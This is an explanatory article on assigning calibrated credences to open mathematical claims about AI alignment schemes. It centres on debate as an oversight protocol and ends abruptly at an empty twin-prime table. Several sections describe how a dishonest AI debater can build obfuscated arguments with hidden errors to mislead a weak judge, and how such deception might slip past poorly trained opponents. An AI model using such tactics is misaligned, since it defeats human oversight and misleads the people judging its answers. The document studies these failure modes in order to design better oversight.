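# Calibrated probabilities for unproven mathematical claims about AI alignment schemes

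## What it means to give a probability to an unproven mathematical claim

An AI alignment scheme is a method for keeping an AI system's behaviour in line with what people intend. Some questions about whether such a scheme works are empirical, and only trials can answer them. Others are mathematical, and researchers can write them as formal claims, precise enough that someone could prove or refute them from stated axioms. Such a claim is already true or false, but many have been neither proved nor refuted. Until a claim is settled, a researcher or a machine can offer only a credence, which is a probability that expresses how strongly a reasoner believes it. The doubt behind the credence is called logical uncertainty. It is uncertainty about what follows from known axioms, and more computation rather than more observation would remove it. It is an open practical question whether anyone can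 give credences that match how often such claims turn out to be true.

### A debate about a large number

Debate is an oversight scheme, a way for a weaker judge to check the work of a stronger AI system. Two such systems argue, and the judge picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case that shows how hard it can be to tell whether honest play wins.

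Alice, a debater, claims that a large number x is prime. Her honest opponent, Bob, disagrees. Alice splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor of x. Bob picks one interval to dispute, Alice splits it into smaller intervals, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge then does one division to check whether that number divides x. If it does, Bob wins.

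Suppose x is the product of two large primes. Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test quickly distinguishes primes from composites without finding a factor. But to win, Bob must pick an interval containing a factor at every round, which amounts to factoring x. Conversely, a fast factoring method would let Bob win every time. So the claim "an honest Bob with a realistic amount of computing time can always win this debate" is true exactly if ordinary computers can factor large numbers fast, meaning in time polynomial in the number of digits. Nobody knows such a method, and the RSA cryptosystem depends on there being none in practice, but nobody has proved that none exists.

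The same structure appears in serious versions of the scheme. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits of a debate a judge must read, and defines success as the honest debater's ability to force the correct outcome. This is a statement about finite strings of symbols: for every move by the dishonest debater there is a reply by the honest one, and for every next move another reply, such that the judge reaches the right verdict. Formal claims also come up in alignment research outside debate. One open problem in *Math for AI safety* (2026) concerns pairs of programs that each cooperate only after finding a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. The question is whether the proof length they need grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

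### Why ordinary probability theory does not help

The standard theory of probability does not allow a researcher to be 70% sure that no fast factoring method exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives the theory's three axioms: every proposition has a probability from 0 to 1, every tautology has probability 1, and the probabilities of two incompatible propositions add up to the probability that one or the other holds.

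If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) and the last term cannot be negative. Let A be the axioms of arithmetic, with P(A) = 1. Then every theorem that follows from them has probability 1, and every statement they refute has probability 0. A coherent reasoner is therefore certain of every theorem from the start, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience. If the axioms settle the factoring question, the only coherent probabilities for it are 0 and 1, so 70% is incoherent whichever answer is correct.

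*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) sets out the two main arguments for accepting this. The betting argument is that a credence of p in a proposition commits its holder to paying anything below p dollars for a bet that returns one dollar if the proposition is true. Someone with 70% credence in a theorem has 30% credence in its negation, and so should pay 25 cents for a bet on the negation, which can never pay out. The accuracy argument is that a credence of 1 in the theorem would have been closer to the truth in every logically possible world.

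A forum post, *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, argues that the axioms require less than this. A reasoner must be certain only of tautologies in the narrow sense, statements that are true because of how "and", "or" and "not" work, and may remain unsure of Fermat's last theorem. This seems right about the bare axioms, but the weaker requirement is still very demanding. Given a number with exactly two prime factors, a programmer can write two formulas in "and", "or" and "not" for each binary digit of the smaller factor, one that is a tautology if the digit is 1 and another that is a tautology if it is 0. The reasoner must still be certain of the correct formula for every digit. Pettigrew's own example of reasonable doubt also concerns a narrow tautology. A first-year logic student starts the truth table for Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), without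 being certain of it, and grows more confident with each finished row, which seems reasonable.

### Good, Hacking and reasoners with limited time

The statistician I. J. Good used probabilities without assuming that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. He allowed a probability to change through calculation alone, with no new observation, and called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". In chess, for example, the rules fix the value of every position, but a player's estimate of the winning chances changes as the player looks further ahead.

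In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking challenged the betting argument itself. Under that argument, a reasoner is irrational if their bets lose money in every possible world, so the conclusion depends on which worlds count as possible. Hacking counted every world that the reasoner has not yet ruled out by experience or thought. Bob has not factored x, so he has not ruled out a world in which the third interval contains a factor or a world in which it does not, although one of them is contradictory. A bet on either answer wins in one of these worlds, so Bob no longer faces a sure loss. Finding a proof rules out worlds, much as an observation does.

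Pettigrew develops this into a full account and uses another result of Good's to say when logical ignorance deserves criticism. Good had proved that getting more information never lowers the expected value of a decision if getting it uses no resources. A reasoner who could calculate without using any time or memory would therefore have no excuse for stopping, so Pettigrew keeps omniscience as the standard for an ideal agent with no limits on either. Real reasoners use some of both at each step, so they can have an excuse for stopping.

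Hacking's repair permits a credence of 70% but doesn't make it any better than 20%, since both can be coherent for someone who has ruled out few worlds. Computer scientists have tried to supply a standard for comparing such credences by treating each one as the output of a procedure with limited computation. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, keeps the definition by fair bets and asks which rule for assigning probabilities to statements scores best among those that stay within the computational limit.

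Barak's *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* gives an example of such a procedure. A network of n points contains a hidden group of about n^0.49 points that all have links to one another. With 10,000 points, the group has about 91 members. Suppose an observer wants to know whether point 17 is one of them. The network determines the answer, but every known method of finding the group takes far too long. An observer with little time starts at 91 in 10,000, a little under 1%, then counts the links at point 17. If there are fewer than 90, the credence drops to 0. If there are more than average, it rises somewhat, and counting the triangles that include point 17 would change it again. Each step takes additional time. Barak requires the resulting estimates to be right on average and consistent with whatever the procedure can infer, but adds that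 a fuller theory of such probabilities has yet to be found.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains why the account has to include the budget. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer can name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers contain the same fact. Aaronson suggests asking which infinite families of questions a person can answer quickly, instead of whether the person knows a single fact. A reasoner can have a fast method for one family, such as multiplication, without having one for another, such as factoring. Aaronson does not think this solves the problem of omniscience, but the suggestion also applies to credences, where we should judge a method applied to many claims.

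### Scoring a set of claims

Three measures are in common use. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When they match well, about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% turn out true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Ranking ability is how well the probabilities place true claims above false ones, and it depends only on their order. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

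Suppose ten formal claims are open today, and five later turn out to be true and five false. One forecaster gives each claim a 50% probability. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated because half the claims are true, but these probabilities do not distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Each probability differs from the outcome by 0.5, so the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference, is 0.25.

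A bolder forecaster gives 95% to five claims and 5% to the other five. Four of the first five turn out true, and so does one of the others. This forecaster is overconfident, since 80% of the claims given 95% are true, as are 20% of those given 5%. The Brier score is still better. The forecasts miss by 0.05 on eight claims and by 0.95 on two, which gives (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.1825. The credences rank 16 of the 25 pairs of a true and a false claim correctly, rank 1 incorrectly and tie on 8, for an AUROC of 0.80.

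The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term measures how far each probability assigned to a group of claims is from the fraction of those claims that are true. The refinement term measures how mixed the outcomes are among claims given the same probability, and it is small when the forecaster has separated the true claims from the false ones.

| | 50% on everything | 95% or 5% | The same sorting, restated as 80% or 20% |
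|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Refinement term | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.1825 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The right-hand column shows how much the overconfident forecaster could gain by restating the same judgements as less extreme probabilities. The forecaster who said 50% for every claim could not gain this way, because those answers do not separate likelier claims from less likely ones.

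Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster understands the claims. Anyone can achieve it by taking a list of claims, adding the negation of each, and giving every entry 50%, since exactly half the entries will be true. Even without the added negations, a randomised strategy can become calibrated over a long run of forecasts with no knowledge of the process that generates the outcomes (*Calibeating Made Simple*, 2026). Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2022), conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, because its refinement part reflects skill. They also show how to remove a forecaster's calibration error while keeping the skill, by replacing each forecast with the average outcome so far among cases that received the same forecast. This method requires the forecaster to learn whether earlier claims were true before judging later ones, which can take decades in mathematics.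 The delay is also a difficulty for logical inductors, which are algorithms whose probabilities no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

Ten claims are also too few to show that someone is overconfident. Even if the 95% and 5% probabilities were exactly right and the claims were independent, there would be two or more misses in ten about 9% of the time. Real claims are often not independent. Several theorems about debate may rest on the same unproved assumption about factoring, in which case one discovery would decide them all.

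Calibration has no meaning for a single claim, because the frequency of truth in a set of one is either 0 or 1. MacFie's short post *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) makes a computational version of this point. If the hypothesis is the only input, the best procedure is a program that prints the correct answer, which needs almost no computation. If the hypothesis is true, someone who gave it 90% in 2017 has a squared error of 0.01, someone who gave it 60% has an error of 0.16, and a program that always prints "true" has an error of 0. We cannot tell from these errors which of the two people was better calibrated.

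Someone has to choose the set of claims, which is difficult because the same claim can belong to many sets. Aaronson asks whether 432,150 is composite. The question is hard for people as an example of "is this large integer composite?" but trivial as an example of "is this large integer ending in 0 composite?" Similarly, one could group the claim about Bob's debate with conjectures in complexity theory, statements about factoring, or things that designers of alignment schemes hope are true, and there is no reason to expect the same share of true claims in each group. Frege, quoted by MacFie, complained that mathematics lacks the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. MacFie proposes judging a method by its average score over the kind of claims that come up in practice. Judging it by its worst case would be unhelpful, because unless the reasoner can solve the problem exactly,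 the best worst-case policy is to say 50% every time.

### Truth, timing, solvers and real systems

When people give odds on a mathematical claim, they may have any of four questions in mind.

A credence in a formal claim is a probability that the claim is true, not that someone will prove it by a certain date or with the available tools. A trustworthy predictor of truth would help alignment researchers because they can propose schemes much faster than they can prove theorems about them. With good credences, they could decide which schemes deserve a serious attempt at proof and which deserve a search for counterexamples. The predictor would also inform decisions that cannot wait for a proof, which is part of the appeal of proposals such as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), where an AI system's probabilities for statements that are already true or false reflect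 its limited computation.

The probability that a claim is true is different from the probability that someone will settle it by a given date. Someone can be 95% sure that fast factoring is impossible and still expect no proof for decades, since the proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The theory of debate has similar obstacles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if deciding some problem in the class NP, with inputs of n bits, required a judge to read at least log n + 6 bits of debate, then every circuit for that problem would need at least 8n gates. The best bound that anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n, so a claim that the judge must read that many bits could be true and stay open for a very long time. A track record made up only of settled claims therefore measures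 calibration on the claims that people were able to settle, which may differ from the rest. Some claims may have no proof or refutation from the accepted axioms, and a bet on one of those would never pay either side.

A probability can describe the chance that a particular solver will settle a claim. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) writes this as the probability that a prover M proves a statement T within a budget B, and notes that benchmark scores for AI provers already measure nearly the same thing. This probability depends on the solver and the budget as well as on the statement, and it bears on the statement's truth only through a calculation. Suppose a researcher has 70% credence in a claim, and a prover that never proves a false claim finds proofs for 40% of true claims of that type within its budget. If the prover fails, the researcher's credence should fall to (0.7 × 0.6)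 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3), or about 58%. A strong prover's failure is modest evidence against a claim, and the evidence shrinks to almost nothing as the prover gets weaker.

A theorem about debate can be true even if its assumptions don't hold for real judges. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that honest play is the best strategy for both sides in their version of debate, provided that the argument does not depend too delicately on single steps. Their theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns one fixed answer to each question, as they say all earlier theory of debate does. But human judges get tired, and the same judge may answer a rephrased question differently. Only observing actual judges can reduce doubt about whether the theorem describes them, even if one's credence in the theorem is 99%. Li and colleagues suggest that relaxing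 the oracle assumption might allow better schemes. That suggestion is not yet a formal claim, so nobody can score a credence in it until someone specifies the relaxation.

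## Debate: what has been proved about an oversight scheme and what has not

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a method for training AI systems. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system earns its reward only by winning. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. They also proved a theorem about an idealised debate. Later theorists have mostly tried to prove similar results for debaters and judges with more realistic limits.

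### Optimal play and PSPACE

In the idealised debate, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues show that, with a suitable judge, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, even if it needs exponentially many steps. It contains NP, as well as problems such as deciding which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

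The proof relies on the textbook result that every question in PSPACE has an equivalent formula that begins with alternating phrases "there is" and "for every" and ends with a condition that is quick to check. A small example, in which each variable is 0 or 1, is "there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which (a) at least one of x and y is 1, and (b) y and z differ."

Alice says that the formula is true and Bob says that it is false. They fill in the variables from left to right. Alice chooses x and z, because those follow "there is", and Bob chooses y. Alice opens with x = 1, which satisfies condition (a) whatever Bob does. Bob chooses y = 0, Alice replies with z = 1, and the judge confirms both conditions. If Bob had chosen y = 1, Alice would have replied with z = 0. If Alice had opened with x = 0, Bob could have broken condition (a) by choosing y = 0. Alice can therefore win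 whatever Bob chooses, which is what it means for the formula to be true.

Suppose Alice has to choose z before Bob chooses y. The new formula is false, because Bob can copy Alice's z and break condition (b). He wins whenever he plays well, so the judge again reaches the right verdict. In both debates the judge looks at only one of the eight ways to fill in the three variables. The judge would still look at only one if there were 100 variables and about 10^30 ways to fill them in.

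### Errors that neither debater can find

Playing a debate well gets much harder as the problem grows. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes there are below a large number x. Alice states the total and the number below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and Bob says which half. They keep halving until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does little work, but Bob has to know the true count for each half. If x has 200 binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^100 steps, so no real debater could play this way.

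Irving et al. (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described their theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They hoped that trained debaters would have learned shortcuts and could justify them to a judge piece by piece. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the scheme with human debaters and judges, using physics questions among others, and concluded that this hope was too optimistic. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

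In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debate about whether a large number is prime has the same form, because both sides know that some interval contains a factor but neither knows which one.

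The judge has difficulty telling an honest argument of 1,000 correct steps from a dishonest one of the same length with a single error. In both cases, one debater says that every step is very likely right, and the other says that there is an error somewhere but cannot point to it. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the error in the dishonest argument 1% of the time. Otherwise the two cases look the same. Rejecting all long arguments would not help, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees and reached about 30 claims in each before expanding half of it. They found that the judge often needed at least 99% confidence about a single claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

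In complexity-theory terms, if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions about problems in MA, the class where one party writes out a proof and a randomised polynomial-time judge checks it. The back-and-forth of a debate then doesn't expand the class of problems the judge can settle, although it may still save the judge a lot of time.

### Writing the whole argument out

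*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works out how much time debate can save. Its form of debate is doubly efficient because the honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater and needs few human judgements.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all T steps of a computation, including her predictions of what a human would say wherever the computation calls for human judgement. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question. Bob can find an error by repeating the computation himself, unless Alice was honest and there is none to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side needs time of order T log T and that the number of human judgements does not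 depend on T.

A second theorem treats human answers as random, because people do not always give the same answer. It also assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the raters were replaced by others whose chance of saying yes to any question differed by at most δ, the computation's chance of ending in "yes" would change by at most Kδ. In this version, Alice states a probability at each step, and she and Bob jointly generate a random number that determines the outcome. Bob can stop the debate at any step where her probability looks wrong. The judge then collects many human answers to the question at that step and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability.

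The number of answers grows with K² and does not depend on T, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A better proof may reduce this number, but the theorem does not guarantee that a debate will need few answers. The theorem is about as certain as a theorem can be, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version with slightly different details in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs by computer.

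A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out everything in steps that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post on this work, gives the example of a model that has learned fast shortcuts for a problem whose human-readable solution would be as long as the model's training data. The natural remedy is recursion, in which Alice writes a short argument in large steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one. If there are T large steps and each consists of T small ones, she writes about 2T steps instead of T². But if neither side can tell which large step is false, Bob has to try them all, and the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

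### Prover-estimator debate and the stability assumption

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob only has to say how unsure he is and no longer has to find the error.

Alice first says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that sub-claim in turn. A rule fixed in advance, such as "true if most sub-claims are true", converts Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims into a new probability for the claim they came from. Alice gains if the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in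 the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error wins back more than she has lost.

In the earlier example, Alice falsely claims that a number is prime, and the range of possible factors is split into ten intervals. Bob cannot tell which interval contains a factor, so he gives each a 10% chance. Alice cannot tell either, so the interval she picks is probably empty, and Bob's estimate is too high by only ten percentage points. After another split, it is too high by about one point. Alice's gain is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains very little from a false claim if she cannot locate the flaw herself.

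The same leniency could hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her argument has 100 steps, all correct, and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that the error is equally likely to be in any of them. He then gives every step a probability of 99%, which is nearly right, and the conclusion a probability of 0%, which is completely wrong. At any single step, Alice can show that he is off by only one percentage point.

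Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption called stability. The split is ρ-stable if randomly changing the true answers to the sub-claims, so that each is wrong with probability at most ε, makes the answer to the main claim wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. For a claim that rests on a majority of studies, it can be much smaller. If 600 of 900 studies support the claim, about 150 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Choosing those 150 at random gives each of the 600 a one in four chance of being wrong and always overturns the majority, so ρ is 4.

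The theorem guarantees Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of d rounds, whatever Bob does, if she tells the truth, knows the answer to every sub-claim that comes up, and makes ρ-stable splits. It also shows that for every strategy Alice might adopt, there is a Bob, with somewhat more computing power than she has, who limits her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus an error he can make small by using more computation. If she lies on a tenth of the questions, she therefore loses about a tenth of what she could have earned.

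This result extends to a game where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. At equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that the stability condition and the condition that she knows the answers each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three rounds (d = 3), each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

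When an argument is unstable, the protocol returns no answer, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), so a dishonest Alice cannot win with one. The drawback is that the protocol also rejects correct arguments that depend on every step, as ordinary mathematical proofs do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of a debate and using their protocol for the rest.

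In a footnote to the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that an earlier preprint had an error in this theorem, the paper's main result. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, while the corrected one uses the overall probability of each sub-claim. Three of the six authors found and fixed the mistake. Anyone who gave the first version a probability of 1 because it came with a proof was overconfident.

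### Results from 2026

The July 2026 version gives a guarantee that holds on average over many questions, and its six authors wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. In October 2026, four of them published a protocol with a guarantee for each individual question, on the same class of problems. The earlier belief was an informal forecast and may still be right about some narrower family of protocols, but it shows how quickly experts' expectations about such claims can turn out wrong.

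In the newer protocol that Li and colleagues describe, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob computes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Suppose Alice says 600 of 900 studies support a claim that is false. At least 150 of the 600 must then fail to support it, so a random draw finds one at least a quarter of the time. Even without knowing where the error is, Bob catches a lie over d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate brings this close to certainty.

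Li and colleagues also prove that no checker can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker who is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human judgements. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 52 judgements, compared with 970,299 for checking everything when each split has 99 sub-claims.

Together these results make precise Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suggestion that we can trust an argument only if it is short or robust enough for a random search to find its flaws. Random search works well on robust arguments, and on fragile ones no other use of black-box judgement works much better. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the forum post that announced the earlier protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's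 mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive schemes, a view that the lower bound of October 2026 supports.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in February 2026 that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. They also proved that the judge must read at least about log n bits if the answer depends on the whole input. In the debate, Alice writes out the value of every logic gate in the judge's own computation, Bob points to one gate, and the judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values. The researchers estimate that this takes around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. But the debaters have unlimited computing power, as in the 2018 result.

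Two papers propose oversight without a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, when a developer may have no truthful system. They show that a single untrusted system can prove its answer to a weak judge if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by restoring the system to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. In a small trial with an image classifier in place of the human, the judge consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times to check computations that consult it up to 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the system can store information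 somewhere that the judge does not reset.

Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, so the new proofs cover arguments that debate could already handle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that any debate in which the honest opponent is efficient reduces to an argument by a single system with the same guarantees. The number of systems arguing therefore seems to matter less than whether the argument can tolerate a few mistakes.

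### From a theorem to a trained system

These theorems concern strategies that exist in a game, but training may or may not lead a developer's neural networks to those strategies. To prove that a good Bob of moderate size exists in prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with arbitrary probabilities and correct them wherever Alice could distinguish them from the true answers. Each correction uses those answers, so nobody can run this procedure in practice to find such a Bob.

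This also affects how developers could test for success. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at Alice's average payoff, since a dishonest Alice cannot reach the honest payoff against a good Bob. She might reach it against a badly trained Bob, so they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues' protocol is better in this respect because Bob's winning strategy is a fixed procedure that does not depend on what Alice does.

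Debate also depends on conditions unrelated to the choice of protocol. According to a summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, debate would give an AI system the right training incentives if developers had a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that the system explores enough of its possible behaviour during training. Even then, the system would have to keep training while in use, and the argument covers only settings where a single mistake does little harm.

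Little of the remaining doubt is mathematical, as some rough numbers illustrate. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a debate theorem and 70% credence in each of three conditions: that the questions of interest have stable arguments, that training gets close to equilibrium, and that the human answers are good enough. If these are independent, the probability that the guarantee applies to the system is 0.99 × 0.7³, or 34.0%. A computer-checked proof of the theorem would raise it to 34.3%. If the guarantee did not apply, the system might still be honest, but the theorem would be no reason to think so.

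Experiments can change the 70% figures. In 2018, Irving and colleagues trained two agents to debate which handwritten digit an image showed, before a judge that could see only six pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is evidence that training can find useful strategies in a very small game, but only weak evidence about arguments in natural language.

### Where the claims stand

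Three open claims about debate are precise enough to be assigned a probability. One is that an honest Bob can always win the simple debate about prime numbers. Believing that he cannot means accepting a hardness hypothesis, an unproved assumption that no algorithm solves a given problem in less than a stated time. Another is that for some problem in NP, the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits. There is partial evidence on this claim, since a problem cannot be an example if a judge can decide its debates with a circuit of fewer than 8n gates.

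The published bound on Bob's size in prover-estimator debate contains the factor 2^(3q), which is over a billion for q = 10 sub-claims, because Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether there is a matching lower bound when ρ stays fixed. One precise version of the claim is that some Alice forces Bob's size to grow exponentially with q.

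Many of the questions that matter most in practice have not yet been stated formally. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks in its research agenda whether debate would have different equilibria if bounded rationality were modelled as something other than a limit on computing time.

| Status | Claim | Assumption, evidence that would move a credence, or missing definition |
|---|---|---|
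| Proved | Optimal debate decides every problem in PSPACE | Debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Proved | A judge who reads on the order of log n bits is enough for PSPACE | Debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Proved | If Alice writes out every step, the judge needs only a constant number of human judgements | Human answers are fixed, and the full argument is short enough to write |
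| Proved | No checker can do much better than ρ^d human judgements | Human judgement is a black box |
| Proved under an assumption | The same saving holds with random human answers | The computation is K-Lipschitz with small K |
| Proved under an assumption | Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium in prover-estimator debate | Alice knows the answers, and her splits are stable |
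| Proved under an assumption | Honest play is best on every individual question | Alice can find splits with low sensitivity |
| Proved under an assumption | A single untrusted system can prove its answer to a weak judge | The computation is robust |
| Open | An honest Bob can always win the simple debate about primes | Up: much faster factoring methods. Down: a large, well-funded search that finds none |
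| Open | Some problem in NP forces the judge to read log n + 6 bits | Up: failure to find small judging circuits for a natural candidate. Down: circuits below 8n gates for one candidate after another |
| Open | Bob's size must grow exponentially with q in prover-estimator debate | Up: exhaustive searches for small q that show rapid growth. Down: small Bobs for common rules such as majority |
| Not yet formal | A protocol that looks inside human judgement can beat the ρ^d limit | What the protocol may know about the judge |
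| Not yet formal | Debate still works when some human answers are wrong | Which errors, and how many |
| Not yet formal | Most questions worth asking have stable arguments | Which questions |
| Not yet formal | Trained language models reach the equilibrium | A model of training |

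## Heuristic arguments: how mathematicians estimate truth without proof

Assigning a probability to an open claim about debate requires weighing evidence that falls short of proof. Number theorists have the most practice at this. Their main tool is the heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone finds a reason not to.

### What persuades mathematicians

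The mathematician Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, looked at seven well-known claims that were then open and asked why experts believed them. The evidence was of several kinds:

- People had checked many cases. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes, holds up to 4 × 10^18.
- A broader principle made accurate predictions. If the primes behave like a random set apart from a few obvious constraints, multiples of 3 should be sums of two primes in about twice as many ways as other even numbers, and tables confirm this.
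- The claim had unlikely consequences that later turned out to be true. Mathematicians derived many results from the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how regularly the primes are spread, and then proved some of them without it.
- Someone had proved a similar claim.
- Non-rigorous methods with a good record supported the claim. Physicists' calculations suggest that a random grid path of n steps that never revisits a point ends about n^(3/4) steps from its start, and experiments agree.
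- Nobody could imagine a reason for the claim to fail.

Checked cases are often weak evidence. Gowers, following the mathematician George Pólya, uses Bayes's rule to explain why. Suppose claim A implies claim B, a researcher has 50% credence in A, and someone confirms B. If B had a 95% chance of being true even if A were false, the credence in A rises only to 51%. If B had a 5% chance, the credence rises to 95%. A large even number has so many chances to be a sum of two primes that one more success is only weak evidence for Goldbach's conjecture. A correct prediction of the number of ways to write it as such a sum is stronger evidence, because it is much less likely to happen by luck.

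Gowers wrote that mathematicians were extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and slightly less confident that P and NP differ. Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance. Mathematicians were less confident that factoring is hard. They thought it probably is, but would not have been very surprised to see a fast method.

Gowers takes these judgements to be about how likely an explanation is. If the digit 7 stopped appearing in π after some point, there would have to be an explanation, and explanations of that sort are rare. On this view, the credence is the share of similar surprises that turn out to have an explanation. A sensible judgement of this kind can still be wrong. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, and someone who saw only the first twelve decimals could reasonably take it for a whole number. It is only close to one, because it is the sum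 of a series whose first two terms are whole numbers and whose other terms are tiny.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many. A heuristic argument for it starts from the prime number theorem, which implies that a fraction of about 1/ln N of the numbers near N are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, this is about 7%. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)² for x near N, so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N.

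The events "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are not independent, because if x is odd, so is x + 2. Independence gives a one in four chance that both are odd, but the true chance is one in two, so the estimate should double. For the prime 3, independence gives a chance of 4/9 that neither number is a multiple of 3. The true chance is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16 and the prime 7 a factor of 35/36. The product over all primes is about 1.32.

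| Twin prime pairs below one million | Number |
|---|---|
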